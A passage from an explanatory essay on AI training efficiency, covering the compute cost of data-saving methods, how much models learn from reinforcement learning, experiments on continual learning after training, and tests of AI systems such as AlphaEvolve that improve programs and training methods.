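The ensemble takes far more compute than a single model sized by Hoffmann and colleagues' rule. Under that rule, a model trained on 200 million tokens should have 10 million parameters, which takes about 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP. Training five models with 1.4 billion parameters, each for 16 passes, takes about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, or 11,000 times as much. With unlimited fresh text, the same compute could train a model on around 20 billion tokens, a hundred times the original amount, so an ensemble makes sense only when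 more text is unavailable.

At Kimi K2's scale, the same proportions would require about 8 × 10^29 FLOP, or about 1,600 times a frontier run of 5 × 10^26. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a run that large is between four and five years away. Smaller gains would need much less compute, and a developer could apply the full method sooner to a small but valuable collection, as in the mathematics test.

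Developers already rephrase text on a very large scale. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on that model's technical report, describes how the team rewrote factual text chunk by chunk and turned mathematics into study notes. The data company DatologyAI supplied the training text for Trinity Large, a model trained on 17 trillion tokens. The company generated more than 8 trillion tokens, including about 6.5 trillion of rephrased web text, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Developers evidently think rephrasing is worth paying for, but measuring how much it improved the finished models would take a second training run without it.

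Other methods are less widely used. Chai and Xiong note that Baidu varies how it cuts text into tokens during large-scale pretraining of its ERNIE models, to reduce overfitting. In their own experiments, this helped only when the text was repeated many times. Developers train many small models by distillation from larger ones, but mainly to improve cheap models. No frontier developer appears to have reported using ensembles, or weight decay 30 times the usual strength, to reduce the text needed for pretraining.

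That may only mean they have not needed to. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes training the successor to Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, some of which may be repeated or synthetic. A developer that can still assemble another 15 trillion tokens has little reason to use thousands of times more compute on each one.

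## How much a model learns from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) avoids the shortage of text because a model produces its own training material by attempting tasks. But a long attempt may earn only one score at the end, which makes RL look like an extremely inefficient way to learn. It has nevertheless brought large gains, such as o3's lead over GPT-4o.

### What one score can teach

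Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, compares a model's attempts at the same problem. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. Training makes every token of the successful attempts more likely and every token of the failures less likely, in proportion to those differences. It therefore discourages every step of a failed attempt, even if ten steps were correct and only one was wrong.

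A pass-or-fail score also contains little information. If attempts succeed with probability p, each score carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, where one bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin. At p = 0.5 this is exactly 1 bit. At p = 0.01 it is 0.066 + 0.014, or about 0.08 bits, because failure was almost certain and seeing it teaches little. The length of the attempt does not appear in the formula, so a million tokens of work can yield no more than ten tokens. A low success rate also wastes whole groups of attempts. At p = 0.01, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no success, every score equals the average, and GRPO has nothing to learn from.

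In pretraining, the model learns from every token. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.01 carries −log₂ 0.01, or 6.6 bits, about 80 times as much as a pass-or-fail score with the same chance of success. Most tokens are easier to predict, and in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord estimated the average at about 3 bits for most of pretraining. The first version of R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, so a pass-or-fail score gave less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per token. On software tasks that take an agent a million tokens, the score gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. By these estimates, pretraining offers at least 30,000 times as much information per token as reinforcement learning on the AIME problems, and at least 3 million times as much as on the software tasks.

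These are limits on what a model could learn, and bits differ in value. Ord's example is a hasty internet comment, whose exact wording contains many bits that are of little use to anyone. An RL score measures whether the model did what its developers wanted. Beren Millidge's essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that most of the signal in pretraining is noise for any particular task. Millidge notes that RL can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in hundreds or thousands of steps, and that training the model to predict the tokens of its own successful attempts works less well, even though it supplies far more bits.

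Millidge calls the explanation speculative, but it also accounts for RL's main weakness, which is that it works poorly on tasks a model can't already almost do. A few bits of relevant information are enough to adjust a model that is close to succeeding, but not to teach a model language from scratch. Developers therefore often train the model on text that resembles the task before RL begins, a stage called "mid-training", so that some of its first attempts succeed.

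### Ord's estimate of the returns

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord tried to measure the returns to RL using charts OpenAI published to launch its reasoning models. Two charts for o1 plot accuracy on AIME against compute on a logarithmic scale. One shows RL compute and the other shows inference compute, the amount used to answer each question. A 100-fold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Because the RL line is roughly half as steep, Ord estimated that a 60-point gain would take twice as many factors of ten, or 10,000 times the RL compute. A straight line through his two RL readings gives about 4,300 times, but a later chart covering o1 and o3 is closer to his estimate, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

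He then compared this with pretraining. Two earlier studies had estimated that 1,000 times more inference compute gives about the same gain as 100 times more training compute, which is the increase from one numbered GPT model to the next. If RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, the same gain takes six instead of three, or a million times more RL compute.

Scaling up RL was still worthwhile at first because developers used so little compute for it. When RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL adds about 9% to the total. When the two are equal, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that by July 2025 its Grok 4 model had used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Ord expected that scaling RL by a further 10 or 100 times would bring one or two more jumps in reasoning, and that gains after that would take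 much more compute.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord read his slopes from a few points on charts with unlabelled axes, and that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the budget. Better methods can change the slope a great deal, and in one comparison at much smaller scale, a newer recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Doubling Ord's slope would reduce the increase in compute needed for his 60-point gain from 10,000 times to 100 times.

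A reader commenting online on Ord's essay pointed out that low information per token cannot by itself explain a shallow slope. If RL always needed 10,000 times more compute than pretraining, its curve on a logarithmic chart would shift sideways without becoming less steep. Ord agreed, and suggested that longer attempts might explain part of the difference. R1's attempts grew steadily from about 500 tokens to 9,000 during training. When length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps. The reader guessed that RL would need 1.5 to 2 times as many factors of ten as pretraining, rather than Ord's three times. Matching the gain from 100 times more pretraining compute would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute, instead of a million times more.

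Epoch AI makes a more basic objection, arguing that RL lets models do some tasks that they could not do before with any amount of inference. Ord's exchange rate between RL and inference has no meaning for those tasks. Ord replied to a similar point that most of the benefit still depends on paying for longer answers. That is probably true when a model is new, but Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

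### Ceilings and speed

The largest open study of RL scaling is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of 53,000 mathematics problems, from which they held back 1,000 for testing. The success rate on the held-back problems followed an S-shaped curve:

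R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate after using C units of compute, R₀ is the rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. B was about 2 for the team's best recipe, ScaleRL. With that value, a run achieves 90% of the possible gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times. The curve is useful for forecasting. When the team fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, it closely predicted the result at 100,000.

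Some training choices changed the ceiling on the model's performance. RL is sensitive to tiny numerical differences between the copy of the model that generates attempts and the copy that learns from them. More precise arithmetic in the final layer reduced those differences and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The ceiling also rose with a different formula for turning scores into adjustments, larger batches, a larger model, and a limit of 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000. Other choices mainly affected how fast the model learned, including how to average over attempts, how to rescale the scores, and whether to keep generating attempts during training so that chips spent less time idle. Small batches and short attempts gave better results early in training, so choosing settings from a brief test would have led to a lower ceiling.

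These effects depend on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues reversed ScaleRL's choices one at a time, most versions reached nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in how quickly they approached it. The ceiling is also specific to one model and one set of problems, which the model practised repeatedly. A larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one while using a sixth of the RL compute, so improvements in pretraining can reduce the compute RL needs.

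Results from 2026 differ on when more reinforcement learning (RL) stops improving a model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two runs that started from the same model, then nearly doubled the compute. The run on mathematics alone kept improving in line with the logarithm of compute, while the run on mathematics and code began to level off. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no scaling law holds for every RL environment, meaning a task together with its tools and scoring.

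Meta reported in April 2026 that the training scores of its frontier model Muse Spark rose with the logarithm of RL steps. By August it had "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" for version 1.2, according to the announcement quoted in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (Willison, 2026). Growth in the ECI had not slowed by July 2026, though the fall in pretraining loss that year may have offset weaker returns from RL.

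### Getting more from each attempt

One remedy is to use a network called a value function, or critic, to predict the final score from an unfinished attempt. If the predicted chance of success drops from 60% to 20% after a step, training can discourage that step without discouraging the earlier ones. Open-source developers largely abandoned critics after R1 succeeded without one, because critics use extra memory and their predictions were unreliable.

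*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu et al., 2026) compared training with a critic to GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs. On tasks where an agent types commands into a computer terminal, a model trained with a critic on 128 attempts per update matched one trained with GRPO on 512, and took an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 attempts per update, the two methods performed equally well and GRPO used 18% to 29% less compute. A critic serves largely to remove random noise, which averaging over many attempts also does, but averaging cannot remove the critic's own mistakes. The terminal results come from a single training run per setting. In simpler control tasks with several runs each, GRPO needed larger batches to match training with a critic as tasks grew longer, so critics may become more useful as agents take on longer work.

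A second remedy is denser feedback, such as partial credit. Ord notes that a score with many possible values could in principle carry many bits, but he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) supports him with a direct test. It trained models to find mathematical counterexamples that a program could check, using either dense or sparse rewards. Both versions beat the base model in every area of mathematics tested, but their confidence intervals overlapped in almost every area. Both also scored 0.65 on MATH-500, a separate test.

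A model can also learn from corrected versions of its own attempts. In the method described in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), the model makes an attempt, receives written feedback, and tries again with the feedback in its context window. Training then teaches it to produce the improved answer from the original question alone. In a related method, described in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026), the model that has seen the feedback acts as a teacher and supplies a signal at every token. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) shows that existing versions of these methods do not guarantee a higher score after each update, and that judging tokens one by one can miss the later consequences of an early decision.

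*ROSS* (2026) measured a simpler form of relearning, in which a model trains again on selected material from its own attempts. After relearning from mathematics, a 35-billion-parameter model improved on all the coding and instruction-following tests in the study. It improved more on those tests when trained on all of its successful attempts, so the careful selection did not produce the gains outside mathematics.

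### Whether skills carry over

Ord suspects that what models learn from RL is narrow because RL gives them so little information. Pretraining on all kinds of text gave GPT-3 and GPT-4 abilities their developers had not planned, whereas RL mostly deepens the skills developers choose to train. Sutskever makes a similar point with his comparison of the two programming students.

Experiments show some transfer between domains, but it is uneven. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model got better and the other got worse. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that RL in any of four domains improved a small model's mathematics, but its performance on logic and puzzles hardly changed unless it was trained on them directly. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward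 Shaping* (2026), small models trained on mathematics scored the same or slightly better in coding and general reasoning. All these tests have answers that a computer can check, so they provide little evidence about the workplace judgement that Patel found missing.

RL may also be selecting among strategies a model already has instead of teaching new ones. Cheng and colleagues compared the Qwen model's solutions to 240 questions before and after RL. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the later answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question, though the original model might have produced some of those strategies with more attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task the original model rarely solved, the success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts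 rose from 34% to 51%. But on many mathematics tests, that share fell even as the success rate on a single attempt improved. Selecting among existing strategies requires few bits of information, which would help explain how such a sparse signal can produce quick gains.

If skills transfer only partly, developers have to build many environments. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) estimated that a billion dollars would buy a million environments at $1,000 each. It considered this affordable because the compute for training on one hard software task might cost $10 to $1,000. Spending has since reached that order of magnitude. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reports that Mercor, Surge and Handshake, which sell human data and RL environments, each have annual revenue of more than a billion dollars. Redwood Research did not expect better environments to push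 progress above its existing trend, because similar improvements had already contributed to that trend. It also expected AI systems to help people build environments well before AI systems could build them alone, so any resulting acceleration would be gradual.

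## Experiments on learning after training

Patel's main complaint about language models was that they do not keep learning on the job. Developers can already train a finished model further, through fine-tuning, but it is hard to do this repeatedly without damaging what the model has already learned.

### Why neural networks forget

A neural network uses the same parameters for many facts and tasks, so adjusting them for one piece of text also changes the model's output on other text. Pretraining mixes documents on every subject, so if a page of recipes makes the model worse at chemistry, a page of chemistry soon corrects this. If a developer later trains the model only on recipes, there is no chemistry text to correct such losses.

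Whether an update does harm depends on the gradients. The gradient of an example is a list of how fast the loss on that example rises as each parameter increases, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. For a small step on a new example, the loss on an old example changes by about

−β × (g_old · g_new)

where β is the learning rate and the dot multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. Take a model with two parameters, an old example with gradient (2, 1) and a new one with gradient (1, −3). The product is 2 − 3 = −1, so with β = 0.01 the step raises the old loss by 0.01 while lowering the new loss by 0.1. If the new gradient were (1, 3), the product would be 5 and the old loss would fall by 0.05. Repeated over thousands of steps, the first case produces catastrophic forgetting. The second is called transfer, because learning one thing helps with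 another.

In the standard test, researchers train a model on task A, then B, then C, and measure its score on all three tasks after each stage. The scores below are invented.

| Trained so far | Score on A | Score on B | Score on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| A | 70 | 25 | 42 |
| A, B | 50 | 65 | 41 |
| A, B, C | 45 | 55 | 80 |

The model learns each task well, scoring 70, 65 and 80 right after training on it. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington et al., 2026) uses R(i, j) for the score on task j after i stages, and defines backward transfer over K tasks as the average of R(K, k) − R(k, k) for every task except the last. Here that is ((45 − 70) + (55 − 65)) / 2 = −17.5, and a negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer measures how much earlier training helped with a task before the model had practised it. It is the average of R(k−1,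 k) − R(0, k) for every task except the first, which here is ((25 − 20) + (41 − 40)) / 2 = 3. Many researchers also run general benchmarks, since a model could remember A and B but lose its ability to program.

### Replaying old data

The most direct remedy is to mix old data with the new. In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2026) trained models with 99 million to 6 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of English, then 100 billion of French, then 100 billion of German. In some runs, 25% or 50% of each batch came from the earlier languages.

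Without replay, a model with 560 million parameters finished with an average loss of about 3.3 across the three languages. With 50% replay, the loss was about 3.0, close to that of a model nearly twice the size trained without replay. Replay requires more compute because the model processes old tokens as well as new ones. Compute per new token rises by a third with 25% replay and doubles with 50%. Abbes and colleagues concluded that 25% replay was a better use of compute than a larger model, but that going from 25% to 50% was not.

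They also tested a method called Reptile, which adds almost no overhead. After every 500 batches, it keeps only a tenth of the change in each parameter since the last such point, which favours changes that suit many batches over changes that suit a few. With Reptile and 50% replay, the 6-billion-parameter model averaged 77.1 on three benchmarks, compared with 72.6 for a model trained on all three languages mixed together. This is surprising because mixed training avoids forgetting altogether, and the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

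Replay requires the old data, which a company fine-tuning someone else's model usually lacks. Keeping users' data for replay also raises privacy concerns, as Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of the field. Learning a language from 100 billion tokens is also very different from learning an employer's preferences from a few corrections.

### Changing only some of the parameters

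Another approach protects old knowledge by limiting which parameters can change. For *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Meta and Berkeley built a model with 1.3 billion parameters in which one layer looks things up in a memory of a million slots. Each token uses a tiny fraction of the slots. When new text arrives, the method updates the slots that matter for this text and little else. It scores each slot by

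(share of this batch's lookups that go to the slot) × log((B + 1)/(b + 1))

where B is the number of batches in a sample of general web text, here 1,000, and b is how many of them used the slot. A slot that receives 0.6% of the lookups and appears in 9 of the 1,000 batches scores 0.006 × ln(1001/10), or about 0.028. A slot that receives 2% but appears in all 1,000 scores zero, because it probably does something general such as handling grammar. Only the 500 highest-scoring slots change.

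The model then learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time. Afterwards its score on a separate set of factual questions had dropped by 11%. Ordinary fine-tuning of every parameter caused a drop of 89% for the same amount of learning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular method that freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to them, caused a drop of 71%.

Unlike most models, this one had memory slots from the start of pretraining. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to already pretrained models and again found that they learned quickly and forgot little, whereas with full fine-tuning they learned little and their mathematical reasoning was severely damaged. Both studies taught the models facts. A fact may fit in a few slots, but it is less clear that a skill such as editing to someone's taste would. Chen and colleagues also warn that isolating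 new knowledge can weaken transfer between tasks.

Google's approach lets different parts of a model change at different speeds. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes an ordinary transformer as having only two speeds. Attention adapts to every new token, while the layers that hold long-term knowledge never change after training. Their Hope model adds a chain of blocks that change at speeds in between, some updating their parameters after every short stretch of text and others much less often. The fast blocks pick up new information, and the slow ones preserve it for longer and can help restore what the fast ones lose.

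In one test, models read material on two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, and then translated them into English. An ordinary model using its context window coped with each language separately, but did dramatically worse after reading about both in sequence. A version with three extra levels of memory scored nearly as well after reading about both as the ordinary model had on each separately. In another test, the team converted Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters and gave them 15 billion tokens of further training. The converted models learned new categories of text better than unconverted models given the same extra training.

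The largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion parameters. It beat a transformer on general language tests but was worse at retrieving details from its context, scoring 65.9 to the transformer's 71.4 on one retrieval test and 41.9 to 67.3 on another. Behrouz and colleagues say that they have not solved forgetting in general, and that a network with limited capacity has to discard something to make room.

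### Models that write their own study material

Simply training a model on a document teaches it little. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) tested a model with 7 billion parameters on questions about short passages, without showing it the passages. The model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before training on the passages and 33.5% afterward.

SEAL has the model write its own training material, usually a list of statements that follow from the passage. This alone raised the score to 39.7%. SEAL then uses RL to improve the writing. The model writes several versions, a separate copy of the model trains on each, and SEAL trains the model to imitate the version whose copy answers best. After two rounds the score reached 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% achieved with material written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. When the model learned 200 passages together,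 the score was 43.8%.

SEAL also chose its own training settings for visual puzzles, and its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5%. This test used a one-billion-parameter model and only eight puzzles, which the researchers selected because the model could solve them with the right settings.

SEAL does not prevent forgetting, and the model's scores on earlier passages gradually declined as it learned new ones. Testing one version of the study material takes 30 to 45 seconds, so the 500 versions in two rounds would take four to six hours if tested one at a time. During its RL stage, SEAL also needs questions with known answers for every passage, and new workplace documents don't come with them.

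### Gentler updates

RL damages a model's older abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods by training a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. The models learned the new tasks with both methods, but their scores on older abilities hardly changed with RL and fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning.

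They propose that forgetting depends on how far the model moves from its original behaviour on the new task. They measure this by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the old and new models give to the same outputs. They illustrate the idea with a small network that had to say whether a handwritten digit was even. If it was, naming any even digit counted as correct. When a network that already tends to answer "4" is shown a 4, RL rewards that answer, so the network does not need to change. A supervised label might instead be "8", which is equally correct but requires a large change. The KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this small network and 71% in the language models, so other causes may matter in the language models too.

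Supervised fine-tuning can reduce forgetting without RL. When the researchers fine-tuned the network on the correct labels closest to its existing behaviour, it forgot even less than it did with RL. This matters because much workplace learning comes from examples and has no automatic score.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a method for learning from examples. The model acts as its own teacher, as in the RL method that learns from written feedback, but here the teacher sees an expert's answer to the question. The student sees only the question and writes its own answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. On a tool-use test, the model solved 42% of problems without the expert's answers and all of them with the answers in its context. Yet the teacher's KL divergence from the original model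 was about half that of a model fine-tuned on the same answers.

A 7-billion-parameter model learned tool use, science questions and medical reasoning in turn this way and kept each skill while learning the next. With supervised fine-tuning, each skill declined once training moved on. The team also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its original training, using about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles:

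| Method | Fully correct answers | Correct on indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Right article placed in the context window | 91% | 100% |

An indirect question might be "Which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025?", which doesn't name a disaster. The high score suggests that the model could use the new facts and had not just memorised sentences.

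Self-distillation depends on how well the model learns from its context. On science questions, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning for a model with 3 billion parameters, but 4 points better for one with 7 billion and 7 points better for one with 14 billion. It takes about 2.5 times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long, and the model still forgets some of what it knew. The student also picks up odd habits, such as beginning an answer with "Based on the text" when it was given no text.

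Results for models that reason in writing are mixed. Self-distillation raised one such model's score on medical questions from 31.2% to 43.7%. Supervised fine-tuning on answers alone shortened the model's reasoning and lowered its score to 23.5%. But *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) reports failures of related methods, which it links to a loss of branching in the model's reasoning.

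### When notes are enough

The last row of the table shows the main alternative to all these methods, which is to place the right article in the context window. This worked slightly better than any of the training methods and put no old knowledge at risk. The researchers made the task easier by always supplying the correct article, but a good search system might do nearly as well. The case for changing parameters is therefore weak when the facts are already written down.

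Harrington and colleagues compared eight methods on a model with 8 billion parameters to find where this stops being true. Two of the methods leave the parameters unchanged. GEPA rewrites the model's instructions based on its mistakes, and ACE keeps a growing playbook of advice.

The first test was a sequence of unrelated subjects: tool use, finance and biology. GEPA improved quickly on finance, by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain after moving to biology. Self-distillation was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above their starting levels. Forgetting can evidently affect written instructions too, because an optimiser given only biology questions will rewrite advice that helped with finance.

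The second test used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, and others that stayed the same. GEPA learned the changes best, though its highest score was only 0.24 out of 1, and its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. RL made smaller gains without that loss. Self-distillation did badly, and its score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15.

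This result doesn't necessarily contradict the 89% in the disaster test, because the two experiments differ in important ways. The disasters were new, so the model had no old beliefs about them to replace. Harrington and colleagues also changed the method. Their teacher was the model from the previous stage, without an expert's answer in its context, so it pulled the student towards outdated beliefs. The result is a reason for caution about methods that keep a model close to its earlier state, but it is not a good test of the original method.

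In the third test, models predicted whether a company's share price would rise or fall in the 30 days after its annual report. A model could improve only by combining weak clues from many reports. Accuracy on future years rose to about 62% with self-distillation but fell with GEPA, ACE and RL. GEPA's instructions filled up with generic advice on financial analysis. The 62% is weak evidence of lasting knowledge, since accuracy on past years stayed near 50% and each later average covered fewer future years.

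Notes did better in the fourth test, a series of linked jobs in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on three-step jobs from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's rate from zero to 40.0%, but that model learned by copying a stronger agent's successful attempts, not from its own experience. It succeeded on only 6.7% of ten-step jobs.

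Notes therefore seem to suit procedures and facts that a model can put into words and look up when needed. Changing parameters helps more when a skill must build up across subjects or when the useful pattern is too subtle to write down. This division may change, because all but one of these results come from a single small model with written reasoning switched off, and a stronger model might write better notes and use them better.

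### What the usual tests miss

In *Beyond Static Intelligence*, a talk on a new benchmark, Asawa (2026) identified three gaps in the usual tests. The first is that they often don't measure how fast a model learns. Lin and colleagues gave their model a batch of 64 paraphrases of each fact, and the disaster test used questions and answers about five times as long as the articles. A new employee would be expected to learn with much less repetition.

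The usual tests also count remembering as learning. A model may recall that a customer complained about late deliveries and still plan the next delivery badly. Finally, frontier models are trained on so much text that tasks that are new to them are hard to find. If a model could already do most of task B before training on it, a high score afterwards is weak evidence that it can learn.

Continual Learning Bench, which Asawa built with colleagues at Berkeley, Snorkel and UW–Madison, uses tasks that share something an agent can discover. Старые benchmark questions put in a sequence don't serve this purpose, because solving one competition math problem need not make the next one easier. In one task, an agent answers questions about an unfamiliar database. It has to explore at first, but if it remembers how the tables fit together, later questions should take fewer queries. Then the database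 changes, and the agent has to work out which of its memories are now wrong.

The benchmark runs every system twice, once with its memory and once with the memory wiped after each task. The gain from experience is the difference in reward between the two runs. Suppose a weak system scores 0.30 without memory and 0.50 with it, while a strong one scores 0.70 and 0.85. The strong system is more useful, but the weak one gained more, 0.20 against 0.15. The benchmark also reports gain as a share of the possible improvement. If the maximum reward is 1, the weak system gained 0.20 of a possible 0.70, or 29%, and the strong one 0.15 of a possible 0.30, or 50%. The two measures rank the systems differently, so anyone who claims that one system learns better than another has to state which measure they used.

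The six tasks also include poker against opponents with exploitable habits, sales forecasting and work on a codebase. In the first results, the simplest system, which just keeps its earlier experience in the context window, earned the highest total reward. More elaborate and expensive memory systems did worse. Asawa cautioned that the sequences were of medium length and may have been too short to expose the limits of this approach.

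The failures suggest that storage is only part of the problem. One agent decided a sales forecast was too high and lowered it, then decided the new one was too low and went back to the first figure instead of trying something in between. Another had the relevant definitions in its notes but dismissed them as belonging to a different study.

### Whether working methods only need scaling

The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that methods for updating parameters may be closer to practical use than most people assume, and that AI could advance quickly if someone made them work at full scale. The published experiments are small.

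| Method | Largest model in the test | What it learned in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Replay (Abbes and colleagues) | 6 billion parameters | Three languages |
| Sparse memory (Lin and colleagues) | 1.3 billion | 1,000 facts |
| Hope (Behrouz and colleagues) | 8 billion | Up to 150 categories of text |
| SEAL (Zweiger and colleagues) | 7 billion | A series of short passages |
| Self-distillation (Shenfeld and colleagues) | 7 billion | Three skills |

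Model size may be the lesser obstacle. Self-distillation worked better in larger models, and replay still worked in the largest one tested. *Thomson* (2026) describes an open-weight model that was trained further with an emphasis on professional work such as law and tax. It reports that the resulting model competes with recent frontier models, improved even in areas that were not targeted, and showed almost none of the usual forgetting. This is good evidence against the idea that continual learning works only in small models. But the developers ran the training themselves, with a full set of the usual later training stages, which is quite different from a model improving through daily use.

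Serving such a model would also be expensive. One set of parameters normally serves many users at once, which private versions would prevent. At two bytes per parameter, a full copy of even an 8-billion-parameter model is 16 gigabytes, so a million users would need 16 million gigabytes. According to the essay, the first uses are therefore likely to be updates that many people share, such as recent news, or custom models for companies that can afford them. Updating only a small set of parameters for each user would reduce the storage needed.

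The larger gap is in what the models learn from. Self-distillation needs expert answers, SEAL needs an exam for each passage, and RL needs a score. Someone had to prepare all of these in advance, whereas Patel's editors improved by noticing for themselves what worked. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from ordinary user conversations to future work. So the claim that working methods already exist is fairly convincing for adding facts and skills that a developer has chosen, but much less convincing for learning on the job. Asawa's team plans to use its benchmark, with longer sequences of tasks, to evaluate methods that update parameters, which would test learning on the job more directly.

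## Tests of AI systems that improve programs and training methods

In the experiments on continual learning, people designed the methods and chose what the models would learn. Other experiments leave more of this work to an AI agent, which is a language model combined with a program that lets it use tools and work in many steps. The agent changes some code, runs it and keeps the change if a score improves. Developers often call this self-improvement, a term that covers four activities, only some of which lead to a better model.

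### Four kinds of self-improvement

*AREX* (2026) describes a research agent that drafts an answer, rates its own confidence, and searches further or starts again if the rating is too low. The paper calls this recursive self-improvement, but only the answer improves, and the agent is no more capable when it begins the next question.

An agent can also rewrite its own program, often called a harness or scaffold, which contains its instructions, its tools and its rules for what to keep in the context window. A better harness helps with every later task without changing the model's parameters.

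Training a model on data it generated changes its parameters. SEAL, for example, trains a model on study material the model wrote. If the material is good, the model improves.

An agent can do AI research by looking for a training method or faster code that developers then use to build another model. The benefit comes only when they train that model.

These activities can help one another. Revised answers can become training data, and an agent with a better harness may do better research. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) calls improvement recursive only when the means of improving also improve, so that gains can compound. By that definition, an agent that finds many ways to speed up training but is itself unchanged at the end of the project has not achieved recursive improvement.

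### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that searches for better algorithms. The user describes the problem and supplies a simple working program, along with an evaluator that scores any alternative. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It selects some of the better programs found so far and puts them in a prompt.
2. Gemini models propose changes to the code. A fast model supplies many ideas and a stronger one supplies fewer, better ones.
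3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
4. The system stores the programs with their scores and begins again.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this process to natural selection, with the language model providing variation and the evaluator determining what survives.

Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a chip. This kernel does part of the matrix multiplication used to train Gemini. AlphaEvolve made it 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The kernel must have taken up only about 5% of training time, so speeding it up could never have saved more than that. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing power.

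AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so Gemini is helping to improve its own training, but the effect is small. At Patel and Han's rate of 1.57-fold a year for gains from better data and recipes, a 1% saving equals about eight days of progress. The saving in labour may matter more, since Google DeepMind reports that optimising a kernel went from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

Gains can be larger where code is less polished. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of a transformer, according to daily.dev's summary of a later Google DeepMind update. But people still have to set up the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead it to valid solutions.

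### The Darwin Gödel Machine

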